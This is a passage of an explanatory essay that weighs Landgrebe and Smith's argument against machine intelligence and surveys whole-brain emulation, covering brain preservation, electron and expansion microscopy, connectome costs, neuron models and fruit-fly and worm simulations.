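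*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Landgrebe and Smith's latest statement of the argument, relies most on the fourth feature and illustrates it with a gamble from the work of Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so wealth averaged over all possible players grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's wealth by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. Someone who starts with $100 and wins 50 of 100 rounds ends up with about 52 cents. The average over all possible players is more than $13,000, because a few become enormously rich.

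A machine-learning model's accuracy on past data is a guide to its future accuracy only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings keep changing the distribution, so no sample of human behaviour is good enough to learn from. This is a real difficulty for a model meant to copy Tao, who has repeatedly moved into new fields.

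But the gamble doesn't show that non-ergodic processes are hard to model. Its rule never changes, a few lines of code can simulate it, and anyone who watched enough rounds could learn the odds. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that real complex systems are much less regular. A change in the rules would mislead a learner, but that is a different problem from non-ergodicity, and people face it too.

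### Forecasting a hurricane and simulating one

Simon thinks the word "emulation" obscures the difference between two aims. For hurricanes, the token-level aim is to forecast what a particular hurricane will do, and forecasters can't tell exactly which houses it will hit more than a few hours ahead. The type-level aim is to simulate a hurricane that forms, moves and weakens as hurricanes generally do, which modellers can already do.

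If brains are like hurricanes, nobody can build a model that predicts every choice Tao will make, but it doesn't follow that a mathematician of his kind can't be built. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, similarly say that machines can emulate the mind only partially, as a forecast does the weather. A partial emulation might be enough for someone who wants to reproduce Tao's skill.

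In the 2024 paper, Simon compares a brain model that loses detail to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that couldn't reproduce the tiny variations in a human drummer's timing. Musicians still made music with it. Anyone who denied that it was music would have to show that those variations were essential to music. Similarly, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that the details a brain model loses are essential to mathematical skill.

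Proponents of this argument could reply that a computer is a logic system, so anything it runs is also a logic-system process, even if it approximates a complex system. A simulated storm, for example, doesn't make anyone wet. But Rapaport (2023) points out in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that emulating something that consists of information can produce the real thing. For example, a valid proof found by a simulated mathematician is a real proof.

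### A mathematician whose thoughts drift

A token-level copy would be harder to achieve. Landgrebe and Smith argue that even an approximation of a complex system must fail, because its errors grow exponentially. Suppose an emulation of Tao starts with an error of one part in a trillion, and the error doubles every second. After 40 seconds the error is as large as the quantity it affects, and the emulation and Tao may be thinking about different things.

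An emulation of Tao's brain could have his skill even if its thoughts diverged from his. Tao's own thoughts would take a different course if a door slammed or he missed breakfast, but he would keep his skill, so it doesn't depend on one exact sequence of thoughts.

Tao and the emulation could be equally good at choosing how to split a problem and still make different choices. If each picked the better of two ways in 90 out of 100 cases, and their mistakes were independent, they would both be right about 81 times and both wrong about once. They would therefore agree on only about 82 choices. Someone who insisted on a perfect match would wrongly conclude that the emulation had lost the skill.

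Errors that always push in the same direction are more dangerous. Chaos prevents a weather model from forecasting a given day next year, but the model can still predict that summer will be warmer than winter. A model with the wrong physics might get even the seasons wrong. An emulation of Tao that forgot slightly too quickly could become a poor mathematician. Whether an emulation would have such errors depends on how well its makers understood his brain, and the general argument about complexity doesn't settle that.

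It is also unclear how chaotic a healthy brain is. Some models and brain imaging suggest that activity in the cortex is sometimes chaotic or weakly chaotic. The brain may instead stay near a critical point, where activity neither dies out nor spreads out of control. Small errors might then grow slowly enough for a copy to follow Tao for longer. Simon grants, for the sake of argument, that prediction might fail when someone faces a hard choice between competing options with little to go on. A mathematician choosing a strategy for an unsolved problem often faces such a choice, so a copy would probably diverge from Tao there.

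### Impossible in principle or in practice

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish between what is impossible with today's technology, what the laws of physics rule out, and what mathematics rules out. When they call something impossible, they mostly mean that mathematics rules it out. One of their examples is the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

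Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's own university, objects that the book contains no such proof about complex systems. It explains why each existing method falls short, which leaves open whether someone could invent another. The authors answer that this would take a greater discovery than calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded such a discovery would never come. Rapaport replies that both physicists could be wrong, and that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

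In 2026, Landgrebe and Smith defended a more modest claim, that nobody can obtain the model needed to simulate a brain. They call this "in-practice unobtainability" and write, "We do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known". They were answering an argument from physics, that the brain is a physical system and a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. They reply that the premise about universal computers is a conjecture. Even if it is true, a simulation would need the right equations and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles.

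This position is more plausible, and it is close to what Rapaport wanted. A description of Tao's brain could exist and run on a computer, and the dispute would be about whether anyone can obtain it. That depends on measurement and scientific understanding, both of which can improve. The figure of 10²⁶ may also be far higher than necessary, because the argument defines an adequate model as one that can ignore anything that doesn't affect its purpose. For example, a model of Tao's mathematical ability may not need to track individual water molecules, since they move in and out of his brain all day without preventing him from proving theorems.

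Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one possible history and would not predict an open, changing environment. But Tao's brain doesn't predict his environment in that sense either. Simon observes that nobody knows whether it will rain at three o'clock a month from now, so people pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. A simulated Tao would only have to respond to new letters and papers as well as Tao does.

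### Building what nobody can predict

The third premise, that emulation requires a predictive model, has another weakness. Saba's (2022) review of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* gives the example of a Lisp program that changes its own behaviour while it runs. People can write and run such programs even though no general method can predict what they will do, because such a method would also solve the halting problem.

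The Game of Life, which Simon mentions, is simpler still. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. The rule is easy to program, but finding out what a large pattern will do generally requires running it.

A "model" can mean instructions precise enough to run, or a way to predict the result without running them. An emulation needs only the instructions. Landgrebe and Smith could correctly reply that a program is itself a mathematical model, but they would then have to show that nobody could ever find the right program, even by training one. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) makes the related point that people often build things they don't understand.

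Saba's reply is a better defense of new artificial minds than of copies of existing ones. A programmer can accept whatever a self-changing program turns into, but emulating Tao means matching a brain that already exists, which requires accurate information about it.

### Other routes to the skill

Rapaport compares the second premise, that emulating the brain is the only way, to saying that people can reach the moon only by ladder and that no ladder is long enough, when in fact they went by rocket. He also asks whose brain engineers would have to emulate, since human intelligence varies and a machine need only fall within the human range.

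Landgrebe and Smith accept that machines can outperform people at narrow tasks with fixed rules, such as the board game Go. They could put formal proof in the same category, since Lean's rules are fixed as well. In that case, a machine could acquire a large part of Tao's skill even if AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith are also right to be wary of test scores. Their 2026 article cites an OpenAI audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, and signs that models had seen some of the answers during training. But Landgrebe and Smith also predict that models will fail on material absent from their training data. No proof of the Unique Games Conjecture or the Riemann hypothesis could have been in that data, because none existed. The article is dated 9 October 2026, three days after OpenAI released the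 first of these proofs. Neither result came from emulating a brain, so the second premise is false for finding proofs.

Landgrebe and Smith's second edition (2025) keeps the core argument. In their 2026 article, they say it also covers practical intelligence, which works unconsciously. They think machines can't acquire this intelligence because nobody could ever supply the training data. Practical intelligence resembles tacit knowledge, but AlphaZero learned from its own games, without data about what human players know.

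Landgrebe and Smith's argument is stronger when applied to choosing research problems, because the mathematical community is the kind of shifting system they have in mind. A machine might never predict well which problems that community will find fruitful, but mathematicians can't always predict this either.

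## What a brain scan would have to record

Landgrebe and Smith's case against brain emulation now rests on the claim that nobody can obtain the model an emulation needs. Whether that is true depends largely on chemistry, microscopy and funding. To emulate Tao's brain, a team would have to preserve it, cut and image it, trace every neuron through the images, find the synapses, and infer how strong each synapse is and how each cell behaves. Every step loses information, and some of what is lost may matter to his mathematics.

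### How fine the scan must be

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, published a roadmap after a two-day workshop in Oxford with neuroscientists and engineers. It lists eleven levels of detail at which someone could model a brain. From level 4 on, each level keeps what the one before it contains and adds something:

| Level | What the model contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | Large modules that process information, as in early AI |
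| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Groups of neurons and their average activity |
| 4 | When neurons fire, and the changing state of their synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each cell |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and how active each gene is |
| 8 | The states of protein complexes |
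| 9 | Where those complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | The random behaviour of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

In an informal poll, the consensus was that an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. John Fiala, who proposed the original version of the list, thought that capturing one particular brain would take at least level 4, while others said level 5.

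Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brains have a level below which the details stop mattering, just as a computer program depends on the 0s and 1s in a chip and not on the exact currents. They accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains, like turbulent fluids, have no such level. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that it is still unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

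### Preserving the brain

In animal experiments, researchers usually pump a fixative through the blood vessels as they kill the animal. Fixatives such as formaldehyde link neighbouring molecules until the tissue sets like a gel. Brain cells can then keep their shape and position for decades. The brain's electrical activity stops, and the differences in charge and salt concentration that drove it disappear.

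Long-term memory probably survives the loss of the brain's electrical activity. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until this activity stops, and the patient's memories and personality come through largely intact (McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024, *Structural brain preservation*). Roundworms have also kept learned behaviour after researchers froze and revived them, though *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026), which one of those researchers co-wrote, notes that nobody has independently replicated the result. Short-term memory is more fragile, so an idea Tao had in his last few minutes might be lost even if his knowledge of harmonic analysis survived.

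The bigger difficulty is preserving a whole human brain well enough. Ice tears cell membranes if technicians freeze the tissue without protective chemicals. After a cardiac arrest, some blood vessels may no longer let fluid through, so a fixative might not reach every region. By 2018 researchers had preserved whole mammal brains well enough to trace their wiring, by fixing them and then cooling them to a glassy state. But McKenzie and colleagues report that, as of 2024, nobody had published a procedure that reliably does this for people. Several of them work for organisations that promote brain preservation, so they had an incentive to mention one.

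### Cutting and imaging

The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals, are about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide. To follow them, researchers want images made of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) about 10 nanometres across. Ordinary light microscopes can't separate details closer than about 250 nanometres, so most laboratories use electron microscopes. They stain the tissue with heavy metals, then either slice it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick or repeatedly shave the surface of a block and photograph what is underneath. A human brain is about 93 mm high, so cutting it into 30-nanometre sections would take about three million cuts. Laboratories instead start with pieces about 1 mm thick, and cutting these cleanly gets harder as brains get bigger.

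This step turns a preserved brain into a stack of grey images. It loses whatever the knife destroys. It also loses most of the chemistry, because electron microscopes show shapes but few molecules.

The fastest electron microscopes use 91 beams at once. They can record up to 3.6 billion voxels a second, but average only 100 to 200 million with downtime and sample changes. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of these machines, each averaging 200 million voxels a second, would need about four years to record one mouse brain.

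Expansion microscopy soaks tissue in a gel that swells, pulling its parts far enough apart for a light microscope to distinguish them, so no electron microscope is needed. With a version called LICONN, researchers enlarged mouse cortex about 16-fold and imaged roughly 0.001 cubic millimetres in six and a half hours. That is much slower than a 91-beam electron microscope, but LICONN used a standard, fairly cheap microscope, and the images also showed selected proteins.

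No known method works at this resolution on a living brain, so a scan detailed enough for an emulation would kill a living person. Fixing, slicing and swelling the tissue all destroy the brain. Light scatters so much in brain tissue that microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 mm. X-rays go deeper, but resolving a synapse takes a damaging dose of radiation, and the researchers who did it had to freeze the sample in a radiation-resistant resin. An international X-ray project plans to image a whole human brain, but it will cut the brain into slabs first, and its resolution of 300 nanometres is too coarse for synapses.

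### Tracing the neurons

Software then has to turn the images into the three-dimensional shape of every neuron. Even rare mistakes are a serious problem. An axon 1 mm long crosses 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart. If the software follows it correctly from one image to the next 9,999 times out of 10,000, the chance of reaching the end without an error is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and many axons are far longer than 1 mm.

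Some errors split one neuron into pieces, which removes real connections. Others merge two neurons, which creates connections that never existed. People have to find and fix both kinds. This proofreading took about 19 minutes per neuron in the fruit fly. For one of the harder neurons in mouse cortex, correcting just the nearby branches of the axon takes about 40 hours.

Proofreading is also the step that has improved fastest. Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, generates many possible ways to join the fragments and uses a second model to judge which results look like real neurons. Google reports that this lets proofreaders work 84 times as fast on high-quality images. The nonprofit E11 Bio gives each neuron a random combination of up to 18 proteins, which act as a barcode. Software can match the barcodes on either side of a missing section, and this made automatic tracing about eight times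 as accurate as a single-colour method.

### Finding synapses and inferring their strength

Software can also recognise synapses in the images and use them to list which neurons connect. But electron microscope images at this resolution usually don't show gap junctions, where two neurons touch and pass current directly. They also can't show chemicals spreading between cells that share no synapse.

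Experiments on the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* suggest that a brain scan would have to record more than the connections between neurons. Researchers have had a map of the connections among the worm's 300 neurons since 1986. In an experiment published in 2023, Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how others responded, measuring signals between 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the map predicted, because some neurons were affecting others through chemicals released outside synapses.

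An emulation also needs the strength of each synapse. A 2019 update of the worm map estimated this from how many consecutive sections each synapse spanned. Bigger synapses tend to be stronger, but strength also depends on the receptors in the receiving cell, which electron microscopes don't show. If a synapse has about 32 distinguishable strengths, as the earlier figure of 5 bits per synapse implies, sorting synapses into small, medium and large would lose most of the information.

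Neurons also differ in their ion channels, which determine how much input makes them fire and how quickly they recover. Researchers have used expansion microscopy to locate about 20 kinds of protein in one piece of brain, but nobody knows how many an emulation would need. The scan would also have to reveal the rules for how synapses change, and one still image can't show change. Without these rules, an emulated Tao might remember old theorems but couldn't learn a new definition.

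### What recordings from a living person could add

Recordings of neurons could supply some of these missing numbers. Researchers would adjust the settings of a simulated neuron until it fired as the real one did. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, researchers can now record tens of thousands to millions of neurons at once in small animals, about 100 times as many as 25 years ago. But Zanichelli and colleagues found no experiment in any species that had recorded at least 90% of a brain's neurons simultaneously while telling each one apart. The best recordings of the worm cover about half.

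The largest animal recordings use sensors that researchers add to neurons by genetic engineering, which isn't currently an option in people. Human brains allow much less:

- Brain scanners such as fMRI cover the whole brain but can't pick out single neurons.
- Thin probes inserted during brain surgery have recorded up to about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes.
- Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes and can stay in for years. If each one recorded a single neuron, it would cover about one in 84 million.

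Sparse recordings would still be useful. Surgeons sometimes remove living brain tissue, and researchers can inject current into its cells to learn how each type responds. They could then apply what they learned to cells of the same type in Tao's scan. Recordings from Tao at work would also provide a check, because an emulation should produce similar activity when it works on the same problem. But a probe that recorded a few hundred of his neurons while he chose a proof strategy would reveal almost nothing about the rest.

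Most planners therefore hope to use small animals to learn how to predict a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules, and then apply the method to human scans. This requires recording an animal's brain activity and then mapping the same brain. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google have recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish and then scanned its brain. Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, says in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that the project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Schons also calls predicting activity from structure speculative.

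### From a fly to 86 billion neurons

A map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them is called a connectome. The main ones at synaptic resolution show how far the method has come:

| Sample | Published | Volume | Neurons | Synapses | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole body | 1986 | 0.002 mm³ | 300 | about 5,000 | traced by hand, from several worms |
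| Female fruit fly, brain | 2024 | about 0.04 mm³ | 140,000 | over 50 million | 33 person-years |
| Human temporal cortex | 2024 | about 1 mm³ | 16,000 | 150 million | 104 neurons at release |
| Mouse visual cortex | 2025 | 1 mm³ | 120,000 | 523 million | about 1,700 axons by January 2025 |

Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* presents a newer map, which covers every neuron in the brain and nerve cord of one male fruit fly. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes how neuroscientists are using it. The mouse and human samples are much less complete than their sizes suggest, because people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The human sample, taken during an epilepsy operation, is less than a millionth of a brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

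Assuming that a human brain has a volume of 1,200 cm³ and that today's methods don't change, mapping all of it would take roughly this much:

| What it takes | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voxels | 10-nanometre cubes | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Data | 2 bytes per voxel | 2.4 × 10²¹ bytes |
| Imaging | 200 million voxels a second | 190,000 machine-years |
| Microscopes | finish in ten years | 19,000 |
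| Buying them | $5 million each | $95 billion |
| Proofreading time | 40 hours for each of 16 billion neurons in the cortex; 2,000 hours a year | 320 million person-years |
| Proofreading cost | $10 an hour | $6.4 trillion |
| Proofreading cost with PATHFINDER | 84 times as fast | $76 billion |

The data would fill about 15% of the world's 16 zettabytes (1.6 × 10²² bytes) of storage in 2025. Researchers have compressed such images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace. The same compression would reduce the data to about 19 exabytes, which the largest technology companies could probably store.

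The dollar figures are much less certain. An electron microscope costs $0.5 million to $10 million, and maintaining it for three to five years costs about as much again. Zanichelli and colleagues quote a full running cost of $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, which would bring the cost of imaging alone to at least $1.7 trillion. The proofreading figures leave out the 69 billion neurons of the cerebellum, most of which are small and simpler to trace. Skipping the cerebellum would save little imaging, because it is only about a tenth of the brain's volume. Nobody knows whether Tao needs it to do mathematics.

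Published cost estimates differ even for a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues say that proofreading one could cost more than $1 billion, while a 2023 Wellcome Trust report that Schons cites gives $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks a mouse map might take about five years and $100 million, using expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER. Multiplying by 1,000, he gets about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each one after that. This assumes that software will do nearly all the proofreading, which it hasn't yet done for a whole mammal brain.

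The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. For mice, proofreading alone still costs up to about $1,000 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, at which price mapping a human brain would cost about $86 billion. This projection may be too optimistic, because it extends a trend from worms, flies and fish to brains whose neurons are far larger and more complicated.

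### What a skill adds

A brain scan could capture Tao's mathematical ability only if it were a scan of his own brain, because another person's neurons are connected differently. Most neuroscientists think that long-term memories are stored mainly in which neurons connect and how strongly, and decades of mathematical training presumably change those connections too.

Sandberg and Bostrom make the same distinction in their criteria for success. A "species generic" emulation behaves and learns as people generally do. An "individual" emulation is more like one particular brain than any other, and retains most of that brain's memories and skills. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains.

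Researchers can combine data about features that brains share, such as how a given type of neuron fires, but they can't average learned connections in the same way. Each of the worm's 300 neurons has a counterpart in other worms, so it makes sense to ask how strongly two particular neurons usually connect, though even genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses. A neuron in Tao's cortex has no exact counterpart in anyone else's, so data on his synapses would have to come from a scan of his own brain, even if researchers had already mapped another person's.

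A generic emulation could still lead to the type-level goal, a mathematician as good as Tao, if it could learn and someone taught it mathematics. But it would start from a typical brain and need years of simulated study, and most people who study mathematics for years don't reach his level.

Nobody knows how accurately a scan would have to record the synapses to preserve a skill. Living brains tolerate a good deal of change. When mature neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, get cold, the small spines that carry many of their synapses disappear, then grow back in the same places as the tissue warms. So a scan might miss a few synapses without much harm. But the spines' positions may be stored in molecules that electron microscopes can't see. If so, a perfect map of the visible connections could still leave out part of what Tao knows.

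### What neuroscientists expect

For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists about how the brain stores long-term memories. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 had presented work at a general neuroscience conference. About 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular details.

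Respondents were much less confident that a memory could be read from a static snapshot of a brain. The survey asked them to imagine a complete snapshot of an animal's brain, down to its individual molecules, and science advanced enough to interpret it. Only 45.6% agreed that a specific memory, such as a password or the route through a maze, could in principle be read from it, and 32.1% disagreed. When asked what else might be necessary, 46.5% chose recordings of changing brain activity. So some of those who locate memories in synapses evidently doubt that a static picture of the synapses is enough to read them.

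The survey's respondents then estimated the chance that a brain successfully preserved with fixatives and cold would keep enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so respondents disagreed about whether this was likely. The median estimate of the chance that such a brain could in theory yield a working emulation was also about 40%. The median predicted dates for emulation were about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for humans. The human date is decades later than Schons's estimate, which is that the late 2040s are possible but it could take another 20 to 50 years.

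Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the conference group replied to the invitation, and people who found the topic far-fetched may have been less likely to reply. The survey's three authors also co-wrote the 2024 paper in favour of research on brain preservation. The answers are therefore better evidence that neuroscientists disagree than of the true odds.

The questions were also about facts such as a password, whereas Tao's ability to pick a promising strategy probably depends on far more synapses. A few errors might therefore do less damage, but nobody could check whether a scan had captured the ability by comparing one decoded answer with the truth. Researchers could begin with the simpler case by training mice on different mazes, preserving their brains, and asking a team that hadn't seen the training to work out from the scans which maze each mouse had learned.

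## Running a simulated brain and testing it for the skill

A complete scan of Tao's brain would show every neuron and synapse, but only at a single instant. To simulate the brain, a team would also need equations for what each neuron does next and the right numbers to put into them.

### A neuron as an equation

The simplest model in wide use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Spikes (brief electrical pulses) from other neurons raise or lower the neuron's voltage, which meanwhile leaks back towards a resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out a spike of its own and resets. For a simulated fruit fly, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used this equation:

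20 ms × dv/dt = (−52 mV − v) + g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, dv/dt is how fast it is changing, and g is the input from other neurons, which fades within a few milliseconds. With no input, v settles at −52 millivolts. When v passes −45, the neuron spikes, v returns to −52, and input has no effect for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to reach the next neuron, where it raises g by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two if the connection is excitatory, or lowers it by the same amount if the connection is inhibitory.

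A connection of 20 synapses therefore adds 5.5 millivolts to g. Because g fades and v leaks, v rises by less than 1 millivolt. In a resting neuron, v must rise 7 millivolts for the neuron to fire, so about 160 excitatory synapses would have to deliver spikes at the same moment.

This neuron has no branches and no ion channels. Real neurons can fire in bursts, shift their thresholds and produce local spikes in a single branch, but the equation reproduces none of this behaviour. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which came from experiments on the squid's giant nerve fibre, tracks the sodium and potassium channels and so reproduces the shape of a spike. Modellers can also divide each neuron into compartments, each with its own equations.

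All this detail takes computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues give 4 to 40 operations per millisecond for an integrate-and-fire neuron, and from a few hundred to well over a thousand for a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron. Taking 1,000 for the latter, 86 billion neurons running in real time would need:

| Model of each neuron | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
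| Hodgkin–Huxley, 1 compartment | about 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 5 compartments | about 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 1,000 compartments | about 10²⁰ |

Other estimates are higher. Schons estimates about 10¹⁹ for a human brain simulated with very simple neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave 10¹⁸ for spiking neurons, 10²² for a model with ion channels and currents, and 10²⁵ for one that also tracks small molecules. None of these numbers is firm. For a mouse brain, Schons's figure is 50 to 100 times the one in Zanichelli and colleagues' report, which Schons co-wrote.

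El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer in the TOP500 ranking at the end of 2025, performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The biggest AI data centres of 2026 exceed 10²⁰, though with less precise arithmetic. That is enough to simulate a brain with simple neurons in real time, but a model needing 10²² operations a second would run perhaps a hundred times slower than a real brain. Moving data is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. If 10¹⁴ synapses each receive 4 spikes a second, the computer has to deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ spikes a second, many of them between chips. Schons estimates that even the simplest human-scale model would need 1 to 3 petabytes of fast memory and about 20,000 graphics chips, which would spend most of their time waiting for data.

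The team would also have to decide how to use its computing power. A computer advances the equations in small time steps, and halving the step roughly doubles the work. If the steps are too long, neurons start to fire in sync when they shouldn't. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, observe that nobody can tell in advance whether extra power should go to shorter steps, more precise numbers or more compartments, and conclude that builders need to test what the finished brain can do.

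### The worm that nobody has emulated

Nobody has convincingly emulated even a roundworm, although its wiring has been known for 40 years and simple models of its 300 neurons run on an ordinary computer. OpenWorm, an open project that began in 2011, made a simulated worm that crawls, but signals passed only from the neurons to the body, so the worm could not react to what it touched. BAAIWorm, from 2024, has a complete loop between brain, body and surroundings, and zigzags towards food. However, it includes only 136 of the neurons, and its makers adjusted the synapses until the activity resembled recordings, so its behaviour is not a prediction from the wiring.

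Other researchers ignored the wiring and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues report an estimate that predicting about two minutes would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Davy Deng, an MIT researcher who wants to emulate the worm, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. Deng proposes adding the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. Such recordings are hard to get because a crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its own width every second. According to Schons, the best recordings of freely moving worms cover less than a third of the neurons. Researchers have never had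 the right data for either worms or people, so the worm's case doesn't show that emulation fails with that data.

### Flies that run on their wiring

Simulating a fruit fly's brain has produced better results. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built an integrate-and-fire model of the whole brain. They took the connections from a scan and adjusted only one number, the strength of a synapse, so that the taste of sugar would activate a neuron that extends the mouthparts. The model then predicted which other neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on live flies confirmed most of the predictions. Most of the simulated neurons never fired, and the model couldn't learn.

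Minnick and colleagues applied the same equation and the same numbers to a different fly, whose scan also included the nerve cord, without adjusting anything to fit. They listed 15 pathways whose role in behaviour was already known and wrote down in advance what would count as success for each. They also ran every test on a scrambled network, in which each neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners. Seven of the 15 pathways met their criteria and stopped working when the network was scrambled. For instance, sugar activated the feeding neuron and a bitter taste suppressed it. Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least about 2% of the synapses onto their target.

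In a real fly, a giant neuron triggers the escape jump by activating a motor neuron, partly through gap junctions. The scan doesn't show gap junctions, so in the simulation the signal didn't reach the motor neuron until the researchers added a connection by hand.

They then put the network into a simulated body. It reached 95% of the odour sources across nine arenas, compared with 18% for the scrambled network and about 7% for a random walk. However, a hand-written rule worked out which side the odour was stronger on, and the network mainly contributed a single quantity, how strongly to approach or avoid the odour. When the researchers removed the part of the brain that produces this quantity, the simulated fly stopped finding odours in a smaller test. When they replaced the quantity with a constant, it found every source again. The wiring therefore supplied something that scrambling destroyed,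 but much less than a fly's ability to find food.

### The "uploaded" fly of March 2026

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, who runs the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. A video showed a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to groom and then eating. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) reported "91% behavior accuracy" but did not state which behaviours the company had scored, or how.

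Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, is more modest. The brain was Shiu's 2024 model, and Shiu now works at the company. In a real fly, more than a thousand neurons carry commands from the brain. The team used a few of these outputs and chose by hand how they would steer the body. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate walking flies, moved the legs. The visual system was "somewhat decorative", because it had little effect on what the virtual fly did. The company accepted that its results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

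Lifelike movement is weak evidence of a working brain. The virtual fly in Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* walks and flies realistically, but the network controlling it was trained on the movements of real flies and contains no fly wiring. Soon after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington reported in *The digital sphinx* that they had connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body and trained the link between them by trial and error. The fly walked, even though a worm has no legs and its brain can't contain instructions for using them.

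One of the preprint's reviewers objected that the worm's circuits do produce rhythms, which might really help with walking. The reviewers also wanted to see the experiment repeated with scrambled wiring. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga suggests that any random network might have made Eon's fly walk, and Shiu agrees that it is "not a full blown copy of a fly". Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, had warned against claiming an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

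A controller based on real brain wiring can also be trained to work well without reproducing how the brain works. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a fly's connections as the layout of a controller and trained it to move a simulated body. It learned from less experience than controllers with other layouts. That is a good result for robotics, but the controller's parameters came from training rather than from the fly, so it may work quite differently from the fly's brain.

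The same problem would arise with Tao. If a team connected a scan of his brain to a modern language model and trained the link until the combined system produced good mathematics, all of that mathematics might come from the language model.

### Models the size of a mouse's or a person's brain

Simulations of mammal brains have come closer to the right number of neurons than to the right connections. The Allen Institute's model of part of the mouse visual cortex has about 230,000 neurons, of which 52,000 are modeled in detail. It matched recordings from live mice watching moving stripes on features such as average firing rates and which directions of movement different neurons responded to most strongly. A later study found that the model got another electrical measurement wrong, and had to adjust the connections. The Blue Brain Project simulated 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex, but it inferred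 the connections from which branches passed close to each other, so they are statistically plausible for a rat but don't reproduce those of any particular rat.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the largest simulation so far, modeling 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. The model reproduced the blood-oxygen signals that a scanner detects in a resting brain. But MRI can't pick out single neurons or synapses, so the team had to guess the connections. Schons notes that they also gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. There is no reason to expect the model to contain the researcher's memories, let alone his professional skills.

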